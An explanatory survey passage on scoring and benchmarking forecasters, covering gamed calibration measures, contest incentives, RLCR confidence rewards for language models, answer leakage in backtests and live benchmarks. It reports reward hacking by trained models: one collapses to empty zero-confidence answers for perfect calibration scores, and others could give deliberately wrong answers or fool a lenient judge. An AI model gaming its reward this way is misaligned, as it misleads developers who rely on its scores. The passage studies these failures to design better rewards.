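Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this kind of gaming is possible for any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They use the smooth calibration error, as Błasiok and colleagues did, but add it up over the days instead of averaging it. Over T days, the truthful forecaster's total grows at least in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep hers to a power of log T.

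### Calibration measures that favour the truth

When all forecasts are made before any outcome is known and the outcomes are independent, a simple measure removes the incentive to report something other than the true probability. Hartline and colleagues pick a boundary u at random between 0 and 1 and split the n forecasts into those below u and the rest. They add up the errors pᵢ − yᵢ (forecast minus outcome) in each bin, square the two sums, add the squares and divide by n². Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), is the average of this result over all boundaries.

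Conventional binned measures with squared errors divide each bin's squared sum by the number of cases in the bin. With that division, merging two bins whose outcomes are equally noisy halves the expected penalty for noise, so a forecaster gains by giving different cases the same probability. Without it, merging gains nothing, because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. If qᵢ is the true probability of case i, the expected ATB is

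ATB computed with qᵢ in place of yᵢ + (1/n²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The first term is zero for a truthful forecaster, and the second does not depend on what she reports.

When the true probability is 0.2 on 100 days and 0.8 on another 100, a truthful forecaster has an expected ATB of 0.0008. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets the same score, so he no longer gains by hiding what he knows. If the number of days of each kind is also random, the expected ATB of always saying 0.5 rises to 0.00125, and the truthful forecaster does strictly better.

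That advantage is the difference between the two Brier scores, 0.09, divided by the number of days, so it becomes almost zero on a long record. ATB is therefore a fair test of calibration, but it cannot replace a proper score in training. Hartline and colleagues propose another fix that requires less change to existing practice. It sorts the forecasts and puts the same number in each bin, so a forecaster cannot influence the size of the bins.

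Neither repair stops a forecaster who sees the outcomes one by one. Haghtalab and colleagues address this case by tossing a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, computing the smooth calibration error on the days that count, and averaging the result over all possible tosses. A forecaster who wants to cancel an earlier error does not know whether that error, or the day she uses to cancel it, will count. Under this measure, a truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

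Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure in this setting can always favour the truth and also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run. They illustrate the problem with a series of fair coin tosses followed by an equal number of events that are certain to happen. Suppose there are ten of each. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that no toss comes up heads, in which case a forecaster who said 0.5 each time looks badly miscalibrated. Her ECE is then 0.25 if she truthfully says 1 for the ten certain events, but zero if she keeps saying 0.5.

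Such histories are rare, so the incentive to lie can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues reduce it by ignoring any calibration error below a small threshold, roughly what chance alone would produce, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. A truthful forecaster then usually has no chance deviation worth correcting, and a false report worsens her expected Brier score. For long records, the most she could gain by lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days.

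### Prizes for the highest rank

In a contest, a forecaster's reward depends on whether her score is better than her rivals', not on how much better. Suppose eleven people forecast an event with a true probability of 0.6, and ten of them report 0.6. If the eleventh also reports 0.6, everyone ties, and she has a 9% chance of winning the prize by lot. If she reports 0.7, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, while her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.24 to 0.25.

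A report of 0.61 would win just as often and barely worsen the Brier score. But real rivals do not all report the same number, so a contestant has to exaggerate more to stand apart. Dividing GRPO's rewards by their standard deviation creates a similar incentive in training.

Longer contests weaken the incentive to exaggerate but do not remove it. With 20 independent events of this kind, the forecaster who always says 0.7 has a 25% chance of winning outright, which requires at least 14 of the events to happen. Her chance falls to 13% with 100 events and to 2% with 400, which is worse than if she had told the truth. But a milder exaggeration to 0.62 would still win the contest of 400 events about a third of the time.

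*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out this incentive to gamble in Metaculus tournaments that pay only the top few places. The incentive can also arise without prize money. Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of participants on its public website, so anyone who wants to join them has a reason to gamble.

Some platforms instead use a relative score, which subtracts the other forecasters' average score from one's own. Honest reports still do best, since a forecaster's own report doesn't change the others' average, but she can also gain by making the others' forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe how she could use puppet accounts to enter bad forecasts on questions she has answered. More commonly, she can keep useful information to herself. Of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus, nine had commented on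 at most 21% of the questions they forecast, and one forecaster in the top ten admitted to commenting less because of the prize tournaments. These figures do not show how much they would have commented without the competition.

The literature on incentive-compatible contests offers a remedy, which is to draw the winner by lottery. With m forecasters, give each one a winning probability of

(1/m) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

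These probabilities add up to 1, and they are never negative because the Brier score lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster's chance of winning falls linearly as her Brier score rises, so her chance is highest when she minimises her expected Brier score, which she does by reporting truthfully. In the contest with eleven people, exaggerating to 0.7 lowers her chance from 9.09% to 9.00%.

The drawback is that the result depends mostly on luck. Someone who knows every outcome, competing against ten people who always say 0.5, would win only 11.4% of the time. Dividing the prize money in proportion to each forecaster's chance of winning removes the luck, but then an excellent forecaster earns hardly more than a mediocre one. Organisers who want a single winner need many questions. They could, for instance, hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most.

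### Grading only the disasters

Sempere and Lawsen also quote a forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell who had been asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. He said he would get a lot of points if it did. The question could resolve "no" only at the end of the four years, when he would probably no longer care about his score. If a forecaster cares only about the score he gets when the answer is "yes", his best report under any of the usual scores is a probability of 1, whatever the true probability is.

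The public often creates the same incentive after a flood or a financial crisis by asking who saw it coming. Suppose floods occur on 10 of 1,000 days. A good forecaster gives a flood probability of 0.4 on 20 risky days, and 8 of them bring a flood. She gives a probability of 0.002 on the other 980 days, and 2 of them bring a flood. The table compares her with a forecaster who predicts a flood every day and one who always states the base rate.

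| Forecaster | Brier score on the 10 flood days | Brier score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 |

If forecasts are scored only on days when it flooded, no forecaster can beat one who always predicts a flood with certainty. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a careful forecaster must choose between forecasting accurately and scoring well on those days. Forecasts of a quantity have the same problem. If only days above 35 degrees are scored, the best-scoring temperature forecast puts all its probability above 35 degrees, whatever the time of year.

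Giving the disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring all other days, produces a milder version of the problem. Suppose the Brier score counts w times when the event happens and once when it does not. The expected loss is

w · q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = wq/(wq + 1 − q). The weight multiplies the odds of the best report by w. An event with a true probability of 1% and a weight of 99 gets a forecast of 50%.

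Developers do this to their own models when they copy rare events in the training data so that the network trains on enough of them. If the data contain 99 copies of every flood, training on a strictly proper score leads to the inflated probability in the formula. Developers can correct this by dividing the forecast odds by 99 afterwards, which is the same as lowering the intercept in Platt scaling by log 99. This correction works only if the model has learned the inflated probabilities accurately.

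For evaluation, it is safer to select cases using only information available before the outcome. For example, an agency could grade flood forecasts only on days when heavy rain was already falling upstream at the time of the forecast. The true probability still has the lowest expected loss on each of those days, as long as the forecaster cannot influence which days the agency selects. Threshold-weighted scores are another safe way to emphasise extremes.

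### When the model also chooses the answer

So far, the event has been fixed before the forecaster states a probability. But a language model asked who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine chooses a name and then states its confidence that the name is right. The event is now whether its own answer is correct, and the model can make this event perfectly predictable by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong.

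Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let p be the model's stated confidence. If the reward is the Brier reward alone, −(p − y)², a model that reports 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average. It can instead earn 0, the highest possible reward, by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. The score is still proper, because reporting the true probability maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, but it doesn't reward the model for finding a good answer.

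The most common reward for training reasoning models has the opposite fault. It pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and ignores the stated confidence. A model trained on it has every reason to guess and no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

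reward = y − (p − y)².

The first part does not depend on p, so the best confidence is still the true chance of being correct. If the model states that chance honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, and a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

The log score works differently. Adding it to the reward for correctness gives a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.073 at p = 0.6.

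| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier reward alone | Correctness plus Brier reward | Correctness plus log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.311 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.073 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log reward, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct earns more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. For every confidence p, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least the loss from stating p and being right minus the loss from stating p and being wrong. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. A developer who wants to keep the log score could limit the confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99 and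 raise the bonus to log 99, or about 4.6.

The size of the bonus matters under the Brier score too. If a correct answer earns a bonus of λ, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p² + (λ − 1)p. When λ is only 0.5, that reward is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct, so the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

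### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average ECE on six other datasets. The Brier score and AUROC evaluate the model's confidence in its own answers.

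| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR with the log score | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
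| Brier reward only | 0% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier reward only, answer excluded from updates | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The model trained on the Brier reward alone started from the correctness-trained model, which had an accuracy of 63%. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. A developer who looked only at the Brier score and the ECE would have ranked it first.

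RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.37, the result of training on correctness alone, to 0.03, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Much of the improvement in ECE came from removing extreme overconfidence. The correctness-trained model was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model gets if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Assigning 63% confidence to every answer would have lowered its Brier score to 0.233. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is somewhat better than that, and its AUROC of 0.69 confirms that it tended to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

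The last row of the table shows a different repair. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text in which the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, so training could not make the answers worse. This prevented the collapse, but the model learned little more than how often its answers were right overall. Its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than that of a constant confidence of 0.62, and its AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance. They suspect that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

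Another reward tested gave the model 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance, and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so the model learns nothing about finer degrees of confidence. The model trained with this reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31.

The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, but Damani and colleagues did produce the collapse in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five possible outcomes and had to predict the next. It could also answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the log score, the model gave that answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The artificial task told the model about the −1 option and was hard enough to make that option worth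 choosing on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to discover for itself that it could answer wrongly on purpose, which may be why it did not collapse there.

RLCR's advantage varied between models and tasks. On HotpotQA, it lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. On mathematics problems, it reached an ECE of 0.10, the same as a separate model trained to judge the answers. That model ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

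### OpenForecaster's score

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward for forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and called the result OpenForecaster. Most of the questions ask for a name or a place. Their use of "Brier score" for open-ended answers can be misleading, because it refers to RLCR's entire reward: 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. This score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

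When trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the validation questions. Guessing would have scored slightly better, because any guess with some chance of being right has a positive expected reward, while "Unknown" earns 0. But the reward is tiny when the chance is small. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.0025 on average, so training does almost nothing to push the model toward a better guess.

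Chandak and colleagues therefore added another point for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes p + p², and the 5% guess now earns 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The best confidence to state does not change, because the extra point depends only on the answer. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On the 207 validation questions, accuracy was higher than with the original reward, and the score for confidence was about the same. Training on correctness alone gave a negative score, which is worse than the model would get by always stating a confidence of 0.

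For yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, Chandak and colleagues used the ordinary Brier reward without a bonus. These questions fix the event being forecast, so the model can't make the event more predictable by choosing a bad answer.

On a test set of 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, although several larger models were more accurate. The score covers only the model's single best guess. A model that gives one candidate a 40% chance and a rival 35% gets the same score as one that gives the favourite 40% and cannot tell the other candidates apart. Chandak and colleagues leave the scoring of several guesses to future work. Damani and colleagues found a related weakness in RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, when their model answered the same question several times, its average confidences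 in the different answers often added up to more than 1, although only one could be correct.

Open-ended answers also need a judge to decide, for example, whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model as the judge in training, so the forecaster could also raise its reward by finding wrong answers that the judge accepts. To guard against this, they graded the test answers with a different, larger model. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check showed that they were correct in at least 95% of cases.

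## Higher scores from leakage, selection and copying

New questions can take months to resolve, so developers usually backtest a forecaster. They pick a past date, ask about an event whose outcome they already know, and give the model only the information that existed on that date. In an example from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the model forecasts as of 1 July 2026 whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The estimate came out on 13 August.

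If information from after the forecast date reaches the model, its score improves without any improvement in its forecasting skill. A proper score does not distinguish this leakage from skill, because it rewards reporting the true probability, which is 0 or 1 for a forecaster who has seen the outcome.

### Test sets of resolved questions

The choice of questions can leak answers even if the model has no access to later documents. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. If the question appears in a 2025 test of only resolved questions, the answer must be "no", and a model can infer this from the date of the test.

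A question about whether something will happen before a distant deadline can also leak its answer, because if it resolves early, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used test set from 2024 had resolved early, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial for similar reasons. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.180 on 90% of the questions and uses this reasoning to get the other 10% exactly right, its overall average falls to 0.162.

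Developers can prevent this by keeping only questions whose answer, whether yes or no, would be known by the time of the test. Turtel and colleagues did this for their Polymarket test set by including only questions originally scheduled to close before they built the set.

Questions generated from news articles have a related weakness, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this dataset. A model trained on generated questions may therefore learn how the questions are generated, which is a good reason to also test it on questions written by people.

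### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the model search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. Even with the filter, at least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

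They describe four ways this happens. A missile database first published in 2017 was updated until 2023. An old article had a sidebar with links to current news. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The fourth kind of leak is an omission. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, so the model can infer that there was none by 2024.

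To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025.

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 0.129 |

The test used only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked the answer. Its ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

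Search results can leak information about later events even if nobody has edited the old pages, because the search engine ranks them using present knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Developers often add further checks. Besides the search engine's date filter, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses date limits on other tools, a block on the websites that publish the outcomes, and a language model that looks for later information in the text. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find test questions whose news contained later information, and excluded those questions. Such checks miss some leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that they can also make a test easier, because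 deleting an updated article removes its original version too, which might have misled the forecaster.

Recording the search results while the question is still open avoids the problem. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym*, then repeated some of the searches with date filters after the outcomes were known. The filtered results from the search service Exa effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of 60 questions. With these results, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080. Its score was 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, returned before the outcome, and improved to 0.137 when the Tavily search was repeated with its date filter.

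### Outcomes in the training data

A model may also have been trained on text that reveals the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may include later information. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. That might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, and Ye and colleagues trained their forecaster only on events that happened after the release of the model they started with.

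The usual test for this kind of leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this test can indicate leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. The models could not have memorised the outcomes, but their training data was more informative about the period shortly after the cutoff than about later months.

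Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Suppose it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)², and the share of the loss that disappears is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no memory of an event's outcome forecasts 0.4, and the event happens. Its squared-error loss is 0.36. If the model instead remembers the outcome and moves its forecast halfway toward it, to 0.7, the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

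Zhang and Stadie also leaked outcomes on purpose. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents by 0.063. The copies did equally well on questions without any documents.

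Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage in a finished model by looking for a jump in its scores at the training cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually with time while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. They compare the model with a second one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Under stronger assumptions, the method also gives the total amount by which leakage improved the score. Adding this amount to the measured Brier score corrects it.

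Among recent models, they found one significant jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The evidence for this jump is mixed, because a comparison of GPT-5.5 with models from other companies gave only 0.034, which was not significant. They found none for the other models, but the tests could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions can also create this leakage. After a model has trained on a question once, its parameters contain some information about the outcome, so on a second pass it can earn the reward by reproducing that outcome instead of forecasting it. Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once. They also kept the questions in chronological order, because training on the result of an election gives the model information about who won the earlier primaries. Every test forecast was dated after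 the last outcome in the training set.

Training in chronological order creates another problem. The model has already learned from events shortly before each question, so it practises forecasting only a short way ahead. Paleka and colleagues consider this an open problem.

### The best of many models

A developer who tries many models and reports the best score will overstate that model's quality even if no answers leaked. Suppose 20 equally good models answer 200 questions, and their Brier scores on each question vary independently around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each model's average score then has a standard error of 0.15/√200, or about 0.011. The best of the 20 averages will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the group's average, so the winner will appear about 0.02 better than it is.

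The 20 models could equally be 20 prompts, random seeds or stages of one training run. The winner's expected advantage on new questions is zero. Ye and colleagues therefore used events that closed in January and February 2026 to choose between versions of their model, and events from March to May to test the chosen version.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, a paired test uses the difference between their scores on each question. Some questions are hard for everyone, and subtracting removes this shared variation. If each forecaster's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.82, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the forecasters on separate sets of questions would require more than five times as many questions for the same precision.

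The results of Turtel and colleagues show the benefit of a paired test. The 95% confidence interval for their combined ReMax model's score is 0.178 to 0.203, which includes o1's score of 0.202, but the model's lead over o1 is significant at the 5% level in a paired test.

Related questions reduce the precision. If the 200 questions consist of five about each of 40 elections, and the score differences within an election have a correlation of 0.5, the test is as informative as 67 independent questions. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole elections at random, with replacement, recalculating the average difference, and repeating this thousands of times to obtain an interval. Ye and colleagues cluster their intervals by event in this way.

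Clustering by event is not enough if one development affects most of the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers political questions about 2025 as of a date before the 2024 US presidential election. If it treats one candidate's victory as certain, it has about an even chance of scoring extremely well on dozens of questions. They recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

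A useful benchmark would also include the smallest difference it can reliably detect. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and independent questions, a test on 200 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 takes nearly 1,800 questions. According to *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), no forecasting leaderboard includes this figure.

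### Easy questions and missing answers

Average Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because a forecaster can score well by answering easy questions. Even on a fixed set, the mix of questions determines which skills count. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers her score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.099, which is better.

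The mix of questions in a benchmark often depends on which ones are easy to collect. About half of the 6,402 questions in one breakdown of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts. Alur and colleagues complain that the benchmark also includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that a competing series by Metaculus includes questions about podcast rankings. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, changed one evaluation choice at a time on a company's data and found that the winner depended heavily on these choices.

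A common correction for difficulty subtracts a reference score from the forecaster's score on each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast at the time as the reference. This works well if the forecaster's advantage over the crowd is about the same on easy and hard questions. If her advantage is largest where the crowd is unsure, a set with many such questions still makes her look better.

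Forecasters can also change the mix of questions by skipping some. Suppose a forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.05 on half of the questions and 0.25 on the rest. Answering only the first half improves her average from 0.15 to 0.05. Benchmarks therefore usually fill in missing forecasts. If the filled-in forecast is 0.5, each skipped question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster never expects to do worse than that, so she gains nothing by skipping questions, though an overconfident forecaster might.

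*EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of electricity price forecasts, describes an alternative used by the platform Predico, which gives a missing forecast the 75th percentile of that day's scores. The penalty therefore rises on difficult days, but a participant who expects to be in the worst quarter could still gain by not submitting a forecast.

### Copying the market price

A model that repeats a prediction market's price usually scores well without adding any information of its own. The Polymarket price, for example, scored far better than any model Turtel and colleagues tested.

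ForecastBench includes a price in the prompt for its market questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and that 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Its publisher, Good Judgment, has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the figures come from the benchmark's managers. A model with web access may find and copy the price even when the prompt leaves it out. Tao and colleagues removed search results that showed it.

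The simplest way to measure what a model adds is to subtract the price's Brier score from the model's. A copier gets zero. If m is the price, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, the difference on each question is

(f − y)² − (m − y)² = (f − m)² − 2(f − m)(y − m).

The first term penalizes disagreement with the market, and the second rewards disagreement in the right direction. Suppose their averages are 0.06 and 2 × 0.01. The model then scores 0.04 worse than the price, but its disagreements still contain some information. A blend of one sixth model and five sixths price scores 0.0017 better than the price alone.

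A developer must choose the blend's weights on questions other than those used to score it. With the best weights in hindsight, the blend can never score worse than the market price, because the model can be given zero weight. A gain this small would also be hard to detect with a few hundred questions, and it need not come from new information. If prices are generally too cautious, a model that copies them and moves each one further from 0.5 will improve the blend. It is therefore fairer to compare the blend with a recalibrated price. In ForecastGym, even a blend that gave most of the weight to the market scored worse than the market alone.

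The date of the price also matters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, finds in ForecastBench's public data that the price shown to the models is ten days older than the one used to score them. On 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the newer price after a correction for the number of tests, and none did significantly better. Dominus presents this as the entries doing worse than the price the models were shown, but an entry could do worse than the newer price and still do better than the older one.

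Simulated trading tests whether betting on the disagreements would have made money. In the simulation by Turtel and colleagues, nearly all of the best model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. Its bets on these won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0 or 100 cents, betting against the market worked no better than chance. The model made a profit even before its forecasting training, which may mean that some of the recorded prices were easy to beat.

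Tao and colleagues used stricter assumptions, including trading costs of half the gap between buying and selling prices plus the platform's fee. Every model lost money if it sold two days later, because prices tended to move against it. When Gemini had access to the prices and chose its own trades, it made no significant profit.

Neither simulation shows what would happen with large sums, because a large order moves the price far more than a single share does. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, calls for cautious estimates of costs and market impact, limits on how much money a strategy can absorb, and tests under different market conditions.

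### Live benchmarks in 2026

A live benchmark collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Dominus, each round now has 250 market questions and 250 "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics. The benchmark fills missing forecasts with 0.5 and lists only models that answer at least 95% of the questions. New models wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard, because early rankings are unstable. On market questions, the benchmark scores a model relative to the market's score.

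ForecastBench's operators have had to correct one claim about their scoring. In March 2026 they began to publish results as a Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √average Brier score),

on which a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, wrote that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader objected that on a single question it amounts to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and published an addendum. The rankings stayed the same, and over many independent questions the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

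Claims that AI has caught up with human experts have also changed. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was a month later. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions, which have long statistical records.

In July, according to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It added that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. A test of whether the leading system, Cassi, was better than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence that it was better but does not show that they were equal. The superforecasters had made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The institute plans a new round with them in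 autumn 2026.

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traces this to the conversion into index points, which uses the average difficulty of all market questions to date. As harder questions resolved, everyone's index fell, so scores published on different dates are not comparable.

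Dominus recommends marking the leaderboard with the score a model would get by copying the price it was shown. In August 2026 that score was 70.9 on market questions, and three quarters of the entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even those given the price would usually have done better by copying it.

Nobody can repeat a live benchmark under the same conditions. ForecastGym combines live collection with backtesting. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four search services every two days while 150 questions were open, and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, different models forecast from these stored results without further access to the web.

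With the same evidence, the four ranked models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts, compared with 0.176 for the market. Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. A benchmark that lets each model search for itself may therefore reward the better search service. But the stored results don't measure how well a model would choose its own searches, and the set is a fair test only for models released before the questions opened.

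## Forecasts that change the outcome they are scored on

A live benchmark prevents forecasters from seeing the answers in advance, but if people can read the forecasts in time to react, their reactions may change the outcomes. A forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road, and a forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper treats the event's probability as a fixed number q, whatever the forecaster reports. McCarthy made this premise explicit in 1956 by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Researchers call a forecast that does influence its outcome "performative". The survey *Dissecting Performative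 Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is itself an action, such as a promise.

### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose a widely read forecaster announces a probability p that a town's petrol stations will run out of fuel next week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, so the actual probability of a shortage becomes

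f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A report is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that the announced probability is still right after people have reacted to it. Here the only such report is 0.5. The expected Brier score splits into the same two parts as before, with f(p) in place of q:

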